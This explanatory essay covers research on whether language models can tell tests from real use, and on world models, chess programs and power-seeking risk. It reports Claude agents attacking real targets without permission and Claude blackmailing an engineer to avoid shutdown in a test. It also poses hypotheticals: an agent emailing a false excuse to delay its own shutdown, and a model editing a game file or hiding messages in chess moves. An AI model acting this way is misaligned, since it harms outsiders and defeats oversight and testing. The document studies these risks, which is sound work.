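*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some false beliefs are alignment failures. It discusses two incidents in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude models attacked real targets on the internet without permission during tests of their hacking skills. The agents sometimes appeared to think the systems and people they were attacking were simulated or part of the test. Anthropic called the incidents it reported "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the agent.

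The essay accepts that an isolated honest mistake needn't be an alignment failure. Its claim is about a lasting tendency to form false beliefs that don't respond properly to evidence, when that tendency consistently leads to seriously harmful behaviour. An agent that keeps deciding that real people are simulated could cause far worse harm in future, whatever its goals. The essay argues that the two incidents are very plausibly alignment failures, because earlier models had repeatedly expressed similar false beliefs while pursuing apparent success at a task.

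One commenter replied that the Claude incidents were mainly failures of capability. The agents had repeatedly summarised their earlier work to save space, and the summaries had lost important restrictions. The essay's author answered that this didn't seem to explain the cases Anthropic had reported. Another commenter blamed Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which describes exploiting flaws in a training environment as generally acceptable. A model that follows this guidance and mistakes the real world for a training environment will cause damage.

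The essay's standard seems reasonable, and Karpathy's conversation doesn't meet it. The model resisted good evidence, but it harmed nobody and changed its answer after one search. The February transcripts are more worrying because the suspicion persisted despite the search results and the correct date, although it rarely affected the answers. For developers, the distinction matters less than whether the tendency persists when the model has the information it needs. If it does, adding today's date to the prompt won't fix it.

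The Claude agents may have thought it acceptable to attack their targets because they believed the targets were simulated. They are a counterexample to a joke some readers of the chatbot transcripts made, that a model that always suspects a test will always behave itself.

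## A model that tells tests from real use

Gemini 3 mistook real news for part of a test. Safety researchers also worry about the opposite case, in which a model correctly recognises a test and behaves better than it would with ordinary users. A model has *evaluation awareness* if it can tell a test from ordinary use.

Tests and ordinary requests usually look different. A test question often has four lettered options and no typing errors, while someone who wants help may write "hey, can you fix this". So if researchers find an internal state that differs between the two, that state could represent the model's situation (*someone is testing me*) or only the prompt's appearance (*this looks like a test question*). Suppose a student pastes a multiple-choice question from her homework into a chatbot, and the state linked to tests appears. It is wrong if it represents the model's situation, but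 correct if it represents only the prompt's appearance.

### What models do when they mention a test

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that an engineer planned to shut Claude down and was having an affair, which gave Claude a chance to blackmail him. In one version of the instructions, the researchers asked Claude to consider first whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

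The gap is large, but the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote instead of assigning them to groups in advance. In runs where the model noticed how conveniently the affair had come to light, it might also have reasoned more carefully about everything else, including the harm of blackmail. A language model's own words also affect what it writes next, so writing "this is a test" could have changed the outcome even if the sentence didn't reflect an existing internal state. The result shows that the model's statements about its situation are correlated with its actions, but not which internal state explains the correlation.

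Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, instead controlled what models read. They gave 35 open models (whose weights anyone can download) 200 harmful requests, with or without an added statement. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real, and 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the answer. Noise doesn't explain the drops, because identical harmless prompts gave rates that differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average. If models behaved better because they believed they were in a test, the two added statements should have had opposite effects. More likely, both made the request seem serious.

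### Looking for the state

Asking a model whether it is in a test is awkward, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore looked at the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For their most useful probe, they gave the model short questions such as whether it knew that it was undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" as the answer in one copy and "no" in the other. Subtracting the average activity for one answer from the average for the other gave a direction *v*. They then scored any new prompt of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) by

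*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ · *v*,

where *a*ᵢ is the model's activity at token *i*. The score measures how far the prompt's activity lies along that direction.

The team measured the probe's success by *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 400 labelled prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a standard collection, the probe scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and ranking the prompts by length scored 0.584. So the model's activity carries information correlated with being a test prompt, and length doesn't account for it.

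The probe classified every prompt in one existing test of deception as test-like, and 94% of the prompts in another. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such tests may look artificial to models. But the probe also flagged some prompts from collections of ordinary requests, including a request to find the two numbers that don't repeat in a list, which looks like a problem from a maths benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Flagging that request was a mistake only if the state the probe detects is about the model's situation rather than how the prompt looks.

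In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "real user" and "AI evaluator", so its direction is less likely to reflect format. They calibrated the probe on 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from benchmarks, then tested it on 100 other conversations and 100 prompts from a test of honesty. Its AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. However, the conversations and the honesty test also differed in topic, style and length, so we can't tell from the score which difference the probe detected.

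They also checked whether the state appeared in the models' answers. A judge language model read 3,000 answers from each model and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer, roughly the same as for random directions. The probe therefore detected information in the activity, but these results don't show that the models used it when they wrote about tests.

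Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that the state did not get steadily clearer as models got bigger. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, it went up and down.

In these two families, the layer where the probe worked best changed more consistently. It was usually near the end of the network in small models and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that large models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. But in the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the probe worked best at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first layer of a 48-layer network. Manek measured activity at the entrance to each layer, and at the entrance to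 the first, the model hasn't yet combined any word with another. Averaging the scores over a prompt therefore amounts to a weighted word count. Such a count can separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but it is hard to see how it could be a judgement about the model's situation.

### Familiar questions

Developers train language models on web text, which may include benchmark questions, a problem called *contamination*. A model that has read a question before might have a state that represents having seen the text, and a probe could detect that state instead of evaluation awareness. The results would look the same if the test prompts were more familiar to the model than the ordinary ones.

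Manek ran two checks for contamination. In one, Manek gave the models the first 60% of a question and compared their continuations with the real ending. The overlap was low for every model. The other check used *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and should be low for memorised text. All the models had higher perplexity on the study's questions than on similar questions from the same dataset.

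These checks are some evidence that the models hadn't memorised the questions. But the comparison questions partly overlapped with the ones in the study, so a model that had read the whole dataset might have shown little difference between the two sets. The checks also don't rule out that the models had read a lot about how people test AI.

That kind of reading needn't be a problem. A detective who learned about forged banknotes from a book can still recognise a forgery. The reading is a problem only if the state tracks whether the text is familiar instead of whether the model is being tested. Researchers could check this by comparing newly written test questions with familiar text that isn't a test, such as a nursery rhyme that a user wants explained. If the state responded to the rhyme but not to the new questions, it would be tracking familiarity.

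### Test format without a test

A good way to check whether a probe responds to format is to give ordinary requests the format of a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options, while keeping what the user wanted to know. For test material in a casual style, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark.

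The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test. The "standard" probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, while the "paired" probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test material | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
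| Real users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded almost entirely to format. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on its output, so formal language wasn't the cause.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe had learned the underlying context, but that seems too strong. An opening line of dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model, so the probe may simply have learned what lines from that benchmark look like. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test, although safety researchers wrote those prompts for testing. A probe for *someone is testing me* should have caught at least some of them.

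Nayan and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models directly. They had 37 models judge whether chat transcripts came from tests, and the best scored an AUROC of 0.714. When they repeated this with Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. In any case, a model can judge someone else's transcript without judging whether it is being tested itself.

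However, some internal distinction did survive rewording. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. Probes trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts. This rules out a state that depends on exact phrases. But rewording a chemistry question doesn't change its subject, so the state could still represent the kind of task in the prompt.

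### Readouts in plain English

A probe can detect only what researchers train it to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns a piece of internal activity into a short English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activity accurately. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although they may make the activity easier to rebuild.

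These readouts suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested more often than it said. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks, but in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. In a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

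The 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure. The researchers read out the activity at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if even one description mentioned being tested. If each description had an independent probability *p* of doing so, the share of responses counted would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

This equals 26% when *p* is only about 0.6%, or one description in 166. For real conversations, *p* would be below 0.02%. So the contrast is large, even though mentions of a test may be rare within a response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are useful only for comparison.

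They also had to distinguish a description of a test from a description of a familiar format. Their automatic grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as evaluation awareness but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers classified 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader classifies descriptions as people would, but the internal state behind a description may not match its classification. A state for *this resembles SWE-bench* could produce the description that names SWE-bench, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

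The team checked the readouts by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. Signs of evaluation awareness stayed the same or became less common on all 11 rewritten tests. We would expect this if the readouts track a belief about being tested, but also if they track whether a prompt looks like a benchmark, since the rewriting changed that too.

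The descriptions sometimes contain details that are not in the text, and they can also miss things. In the blackmail test, they revealed evaluation awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because the 50 points covered so little of each response. Even descriptions taken right next to where the model wrote that it suspected a test didn't include that suspicion.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that reading models' internal activity had become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team judged that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

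### Changing the activity

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the state that their probe found. They told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on a set of questions, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. When they pushed the model's activity along the probe's direction, it regained less than 5% of the lost accuracy. They suggest that the model wasn't using this state to decide how well to answer.

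The researchers also tried 15 directions that a different method had extracted from the model's activity. The best restored 25% of the lost accuracy, but a direction for Japanese emoticons restored about 22%. We can therefore infer little about what a direction represents from an effect of that size.

Heidari and colleagues had more success in changing what models wrote. Pushing Qwen3-8B towards the "AI evaluator" side of their probe raised the judge's rating of its evaluation awareness by up to about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But they built the probe's direction partly from words about evaluation, so the push might just make the model more likely to use such words, without making it represent its situation as a test.

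The interventions by Nayan and colleagues are stronger evidence that a model uses its distinction between tests and real use, because they changed more than the model's choice of words. The team shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. This changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, while random shifts of the same size had no such effect.

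Yet pushing the model towards "evaluation" made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas telling models that a grader would assess their answers had made them less likely to comply. This is puzzling, because one would expect similar effects if both made a model believe that someone was testing it. The comparison is imperfect, since the figures for telling models about a grader are an average over 35 models. Still, the state produced by the push might mean something closer to "nothing here is real", which could make a harmful request seem harmless.

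The distinction a model draws may have no convenient name. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers can locate an internal state, measure it and use it to change behaviour without knowing what distinction it represents for the model. The label "evaluation awareness" comes from the people who chose the prompts, and may not describe the distinction the model draws.

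An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives stronger evidence about what a model's internal activity represents. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took English descriptions of its activity, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt the activity from the edited descriptions, and used it to push the model in the direction of the edit. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random push. The edit didn't add any odd numbers to the description, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward, which is a fact about its task but not about whether the task was a test.

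### What training could have rewarded

On a teleosemantic theory, we also need to know what training selected the state to track. Heidari and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. They found that the state already separated test prompts from ordinary ones after pre-training. Telling an exam question from a chat message helps a model predict text, because different words tend to follow each. So at this stage, the state's most plausible function is to track a kind of text.

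Fine-tuning made the separation clearer and changed the direction considerably, though the direction hardly changed after the first stage. Fine-tuning may have given the state a new function, or a model trained to answer questions may need to recognise kinds of question more reliably.

It is less clear that training ever rewarded a model for knowing whether it was in a test. Reinforcement learning scores every answer, so a state that always meant "this will be scored" would earn no extra reward. But which answers score well does vary, so training can select for states that represent what a particular grader rewards. The experiment with odd and even numbers fits this. To select for a state that distinguishes tests from real use, training would need to include both, or at least good imitations of both, and reward different responses to them.

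A causal theory has a weaker requirement. On a simple version, the state is about tests if tests reliably cause it. But formats common in tests also cause it, and more directly. In Devbunova's experiment, the standard probe responded to the format even when there was no test. A structural theory doesn't settle what the state is about either, because a single scale from "ordinary" to "test-like" has so little structure that it could match a range of situations or a range of formats equally well.

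### Separating a test from something that looks like one

A state that means *someone is testing me* should respond to information about what a format indicates, as well as to the format itself. Suppose 90% of test prompts have lettered answer options, but only 1% of ordinary requests do. Seeing lettered options should then multiply the odds of a test by

0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

Now suppose the model is told in its instructions that it is working on a homework site, where 60% of ordinary requests have lettered options. Lettered options should then multiply the odds of a test by only 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5.

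Researchers could show a model the same biology question with and without this explanation. The explanation should weaken a state about being tested but leave one about resembling a benchmark unchanged, because the question looks the same. Researchers could also take a casually written request and add credible information that the current testers write casually. This should strengthen a state about being tested but not one about resembling a benchmark. The added text should avoid words such as "test" where possible, so that a probe can't succeed just by responding to those words.

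An intervention could then check how the model uses the state. If researchers strengthen a state that means *someone is testing me*, the model should expect more strongly that someone will score its answer and that an email it sends won't reach a real person. These expectations should change together in any prompt format, and more than they do after a random change to the model's internal state. Strengthening a state about benchmark format might instead make the model answer with a single letter. If the state is about the model's own situation, strengthening it should also affect what the model expects in its current conversation more than what it says about someone else's transcript.

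Even a state that passed these tests could be wrong. If a test prompt is identical to a real request, the model's activity will be the same in both cases. A state can't track a difference that is absent from the model's input, but it can still be about that difference and misrepresent it.

### Why this matters for safety testing

Safety tests are useful only if a model's behaviour in them tells developers something about its behaviour in use. Suppose that, in the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it was in a test in 90% of runs. With the rates that Anthropic found, the overall rate of blackmail would be

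0.90 × 6.5% + 0.10 × 55.1% ≈ 11.4%.

If the model then judged every similar situation in use to be real, and if that judgement caused the difference, the rate would be about 55%. If something else caused the difference, removing the model's suspicion might hardly change its behaviour.

What the state represents also affects how developers should respond. If a model reacts only to benchmark format, rewriting the tests to look like ordinary requests would largely solve the problem. If it represents whether it is being tested, it may still recognise a rewritten test from other evidence. A monitor that detects only format would show less evaluation awareness after the rewriting in both cases, and would falsely reassure developers in the second.

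Nayan and colleagues recommend testing models with matched pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and reporting the difference in behaviour for each kind of cue. They also recommend using interventions and random controls to confirm what a probe finds. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer considered the results reliable.

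## A chess program and a general planning agent

Chess programs have played better than people for at least 25 years, and they plan many moves ahead. Yet hardly anyone considers them dangerous, and nobody needs to disguise a safety test to stop them from recognising it. An agent that could plan equally well in offices, markets and laboratories would worry many more people. One possible explanation is that the chess program models only a board, while the agent would model the actual world and its own place in it.

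### What AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its chess network receives the current position, the seven before it and a few other facts, such as who may still castle. It computes a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

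The network starts with random weights and trains without human games. The program plays itself, and gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual results. Because the search looks ahead, its choices stay slightly better than the network's first guesses, so the network can keep improving by learning to match them.

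In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes on positions from 100,000 recorded games to look for human chess concepts in the network. One concept was the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe halfway through the network predicted this score with an *R*² above 0.75. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Its accuracy increased from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's options before the search begins.

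The probe's mistakes had a pattern. In the 12 most extreme cases where it rated a position better for White than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network apparently allows for the capture, which Stockfish's score for a single position doesn't need to do because Stockfish has separate code for following exchanges of pieces to the end.

These are correlations, and McGrath and colleagues warn that the network might contain something that merely accompanies a human concept. Interventions are also difficult, because the rules of chess tie many concepts together. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) went further, extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and having four leading grandmasters study examples of them. So AlphaZero's knowledge exceeds ours in places, but it is limited to chess.

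If a chess network plays two games with the same moves, one against a bored child and the other against a champion who is about to faint, its inputs are identical, and so is its activity. On a causal theory, the network's states are about positions, because the players affect those states only through their moves. A careless move carries a little information about the player, but no state responds to carelessness separately from the position.

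Teleosemantic theories give the same answer, because training rewarded the network only for predicting moves and results in games that no person played. Structural theories do too, because the relations among the network's states match relations between chess positions but not the relation between a computer and the person who can unplug it. None of this ties the states to a particular wooden board, since, as with Othello-GPT, they fit any game with the same moves.

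### Whether a chess program tries to win

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. No opponent can persuade Stockfish to play less well, and it changes its plans whenever something blocks them. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to pursue its objectives just as persistently.

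*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a chess program doesn't try to win in any ordinary sense. It doesn't seek out more games, set traps specifically for weak opponents, or protest when someone makes an illegal move. The post adds that the program can't tell that the boards it receives come from the same game. That is wrong about AlphaZero, whose input includes earlier positions, but the rest of the objection doesn't depend on that claim.

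The post's main argument is that many different goals would produce the same legal chess moves as the goal of winning, but only a few of them would still look like trying to win if the program could also send emails or bribe referees. Training on chess does not favor those few, and using part of the network to consider referees would take capacity away from chess.

One reader replied that MIRI had claimed a superintelligent system would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, not that Stockfish itself would become dangerous. A MIRI researcher who had worked on the essay agreed, and argued that chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because they have very few possible outputs. Someone could list all the outputs in advance and check whether any might kill people, which is impossible for a general system.

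The post's author answered that the right criterion was narrow training, not the number of outputs. A language model could learn to play chess well without acquiring any desire to win, because its training would reward only good moves. A third explanation, from another commenter, was that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, has concepts only for the Go board and the opponent's possible moves, while language models learn from enough text to develop concepts for much more.

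Part of this dispute is about the word "goal". The post's author wants a goal to be a simple description that predicts what a system does everywhere, and "trying to win" doesn't predict that a chess program will ignore someone about to unplug it. MIRI only requires the description to work within the system's domain. Both can be right about Stockfish. The disagreement over why Stockfish is safe is more serious, because the three explanations have different implications for other systems.

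### Few outputs, narrow training or no concepts beyond the board

All three explanations fit AlphaZero, so it can't help us choose between them, but a language model that plays chess can. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was good at chess even though, unlike earlier machine-learning programs, it wasn't explicitly designed for games.

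AlphaZero's network has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 outputs for moves, most of them illegal in any given position. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different replies of 100 tokens. But developers could connect the language model to a program that accepts only legal chess moves. The model would then have as few usable outputs as AlphaZero, but it would still have its broad training and many concepts unrelated to chess.

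| System | Few outputs | Narrow training | No concepts beyond the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that can only enter chess moves | Yes | No | No |
| Language model that plays chess on an ordinary computer | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero's network connected to a keyboard | No | Yes | Yes |

The language model that can only enter moves could do very little harm, which supports the MIRI researcher's position. It could still lose on purpose to flatter someone, or send a message by choosing between equally good moves. At one bit per move and eight bits per letter, a 40-move game could carry five letters. AlphaZero could make the same moves, but it has no concept of a person who might read a message in them.

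Listing a system's outputs is also useful only if we know what they do. A switch with only two positions might launch a missile, while AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs are harmless because chess moves normally change nothing except the game.

If AlphaZero's network were connected to a keyboard, it would type nonsense. It might delete a file by accident, but it couldn't work out which file was worth deleting. This favours the third explanation, at least for deliberate harm. Having few outputs also helps prevent accidents.

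Suppose the language model is losing a game on an ordinary computer, which stores the position in a file. The model could edit the file to give itself another queen. To plan that edit, it would have to connect the file with the game, which AlphaZero can't do.

One could defend the post by saying that chess training never rewarded editing files, which is true if the model could only enter moves during training. But if it trained on the ordinary computer and received a reward for every recorded win, training would have strengthened file editing whenever the model tried it. How narrow the training was therefore depends on everything the model could do to earn the reward.

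AlphaZero lacks wider concepts because its training was narrow. Nothing beyond the board affected its inputs or its reward. A language model fine-tuned on chess can still have wider concepts, because this narrow training needn't erase what it learned about people and computers in pre-training.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

AlphaZero pursues one goal. Some researchers hoped to build agents that could pursue many goals without learning how their environment works. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system could simply react to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of its environment.

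Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can fully observe the current state and has at least two possible actions. The probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ must not change over time, and it must be possible to get from every state to every other.

The agent receives goals, each made up of sub-goals that it must complete in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how developers built or trained the agent.

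Suppose such an agent controls a robot near a heavy door that opens on half of all pushes and then closes again. We want to recover this probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it. We give it an either-or goal:

- turn left first, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most *k* times; or
- turn right first, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than *k* times.

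The first turn shows which half of the goal the agent has chosen. If *k* is 20, the door will almost certainly open more than 20 times, so a competent agent turns right. If *k* is 80, it turns left. We raise *k* by one until the agent switches from right to left, then divide that value of *k* by 100. A perfect agent switches at 50, which gives the correct probability of 0.5. Repeating the procedure for other actions and states recovers the rest of the model.

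If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with 100 pushes has 201 sub-goals. With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is therefore at most

√(0.5 / (200 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.053.

The formula is conservative. In this example, turning left when *k* is 49 would succeed at most 46% of the time, against 54% for turning right. Turning left therefore gives only about 85% of the best possible chance, and the agent must reach 90%. The same is true of turning right when *k* is 50, so the agent has to switch from right to left exactly there.

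Agents that often fail can still contain a good model if they can pursue long enough goals. But the theorem allows them to miss rare events. If the door opened on one push in 1,000, the agent would turn left even when *k* was 0, and we would estimate the probability as zero. An agent could be very capable without having learned about something that almost never happens to it, such as someone switching it off.

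The theorem also has an exception for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything.

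### Which environment the agent models

The theorem doesn't show that a general agent models the actual world, because its "environment" can be any system that meets the assumptions. The 20 states in the experiment, for example, didn't represent anything. "General" here means able to achieve many goals in one environment, so a program that could produce many different arrangements of pieces in a simple board game might count as general, and it would contain a model of that game.

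If developers trained the door robot in a simulator where the door opened on 50% of pushes, and the real door opens on 30%, the procedure would still return 0.5. The theorem guarantees that the recovered model fits the environment in which the agent is competent, which here is the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish whether 0.5 is a mistake about the real door or a correct estimate for the simulated one. As with the robot on the oily floor, that requires a theory of content.

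The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues say the agent's choices encode the model, but that this doesn't prove the agent plans with it or settle what the agent knows. The procedure resembles a probe in this respect. A structural theory also requires the agent's processing to exploit the match between model and environment, so researchers would still have to intervene on the network to test whether it does.

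Still, the theorem makes it less plausible that an agent could achieve many long-term goals in a company while knowing nothing about people. If the theorem carries over to a setting that messy, the agent's choices would have to encode how staff and customers usually respond, because its success would depend on those responses. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to require at least as much of an agent.

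### Plans that run through people and power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why this kind of model could be dangerous. The report is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. They also have *strategic awareness*, which means that those models represent fairly accurately what would happen if the systems gained or kept power over people and the real-world environment.

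A strategically aware system could answer, about as well as a person, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also plan with the models it uses to answer them. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero and AlphaGo as planners but denies that AlphaGo has strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. This is close to the third explanation of why chess programs are safe.

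Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner that can recognise ways of getting it may try to do so. AlphaZero does something similar in chess. McGrath and colleagues found that its estimates depended mainly on the number and value of the pieces early in training, and that the mobility of the pieces became important later. Having more available moves helps a player win, whatever the exact plan. AlphaZero seeks this kind of power only within the game because its model covers only the board.

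A general planning agent might instead manage a company's inventory. The company plans to turn off the agent's server on Friday, which will make some orders late. If the agent plans using a model of this situation, it might notice that the IT manager can postpone the shutdown, and email the manager a convincing excuse to do so. The agent doesn't need to fear being turned off to do this, because staying on is a way to get the orders out.

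*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's argument the precondition that some systems will know they are AIs and be able to tell training from deployment. The stock agent needs at least part of this, because knowing that a server will shut down on Friday gives it no reason to act unless it connects that server with its own ability to fill orders.

An accurate model makes deliberate power-seeking possible but isn't enough to cause it. In a later essay, Carlsmith lists further requirements. The system's plans must drive its behaviour, and it must consider options that involve seizing power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead to use that power. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. The system must also prefer seizing power to its best alternative, given the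 chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way.

### What each theory would require

Whether the stock agent models the real IT manager depends on the theory of content. On a simple causal theory, the agent must have states that the manager's actual decisions reliably affect. An up-to-date calendar and a working email account could provide this connection, but we would still have to explain why the states are about the manager and not the emails. To represent its own position, the agent would also need information about which server it runs on.

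On a teleosemantic theory, whether the agent's states represent people depends on whether training rewarded it for tracking how people respond. If it trained in a real company, and its reward depended on deliveries that real colleagues could delay, its states could have the function of tracking such people. If it trained with chatbots playing its colleagues, a strict version of the theory implies that its states are about the chatbots. If their function is more general, such as tracking whoever answers the emails, they would be about the real manager too.

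A structural theory requires the agent's states to match the relations between the manager, the server and the orders, and requires its planning to rely on this match. Researchers could test for this reliance by changing the state that links the manager to the shutdown so that it links the head of security to the shutdown instead. If the agent then wrote to the head of security, its planning would be using that link. But another company could have the same arrangement of people and servers, so the agent's current connections would have to determine which company the model is about.

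Depending on the theory, an agent that trained with chatbots could therefore have an accurate model of real people or lack one, but under every theory the email is in the manager's inbox.

### A model of the world without a goal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a system that models the world but doesn't try to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this "Scientist AI" as having two parts. A world model learns which theories might explain the observed data and how probable each is. An inference machine uses these theories to assign probabilities to possible answers to questions.

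For example, the system might give a 70% probability to a theory on which the IT manager usually agrees to requests, and 30% to one on which the manager usually refuses. If the first theory gives the stock agent's email a 90% chance of working and the second gives it 10%, the system would answer

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66%.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes using such a system as a guardrail on other AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm and block it if the risk was too high. The system itself would have no memory or goals.

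A good guardrail would need a detailed model of people. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that an AI system's actions can have unexpected social consequences as well as physical ones, so a world model that covers only physics would miss many of them. To detect what is wrong with the stock agent's email, the guardrail must represent the manager, the excuse and what the agent would gain. Its model would therefore contain about as much information about power as a strategically aware agent's. But the guardrail wouldn't be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, because it wouldn't use this information to make plans of its own.

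If the Scientist AI works as Bengio intends, an accurate model of people and power isn't dangerous by itself. The general-agents theorem doesn't count against this, because it shows only that a general agent must contain a world model, not that a system with a world model must be an agent.

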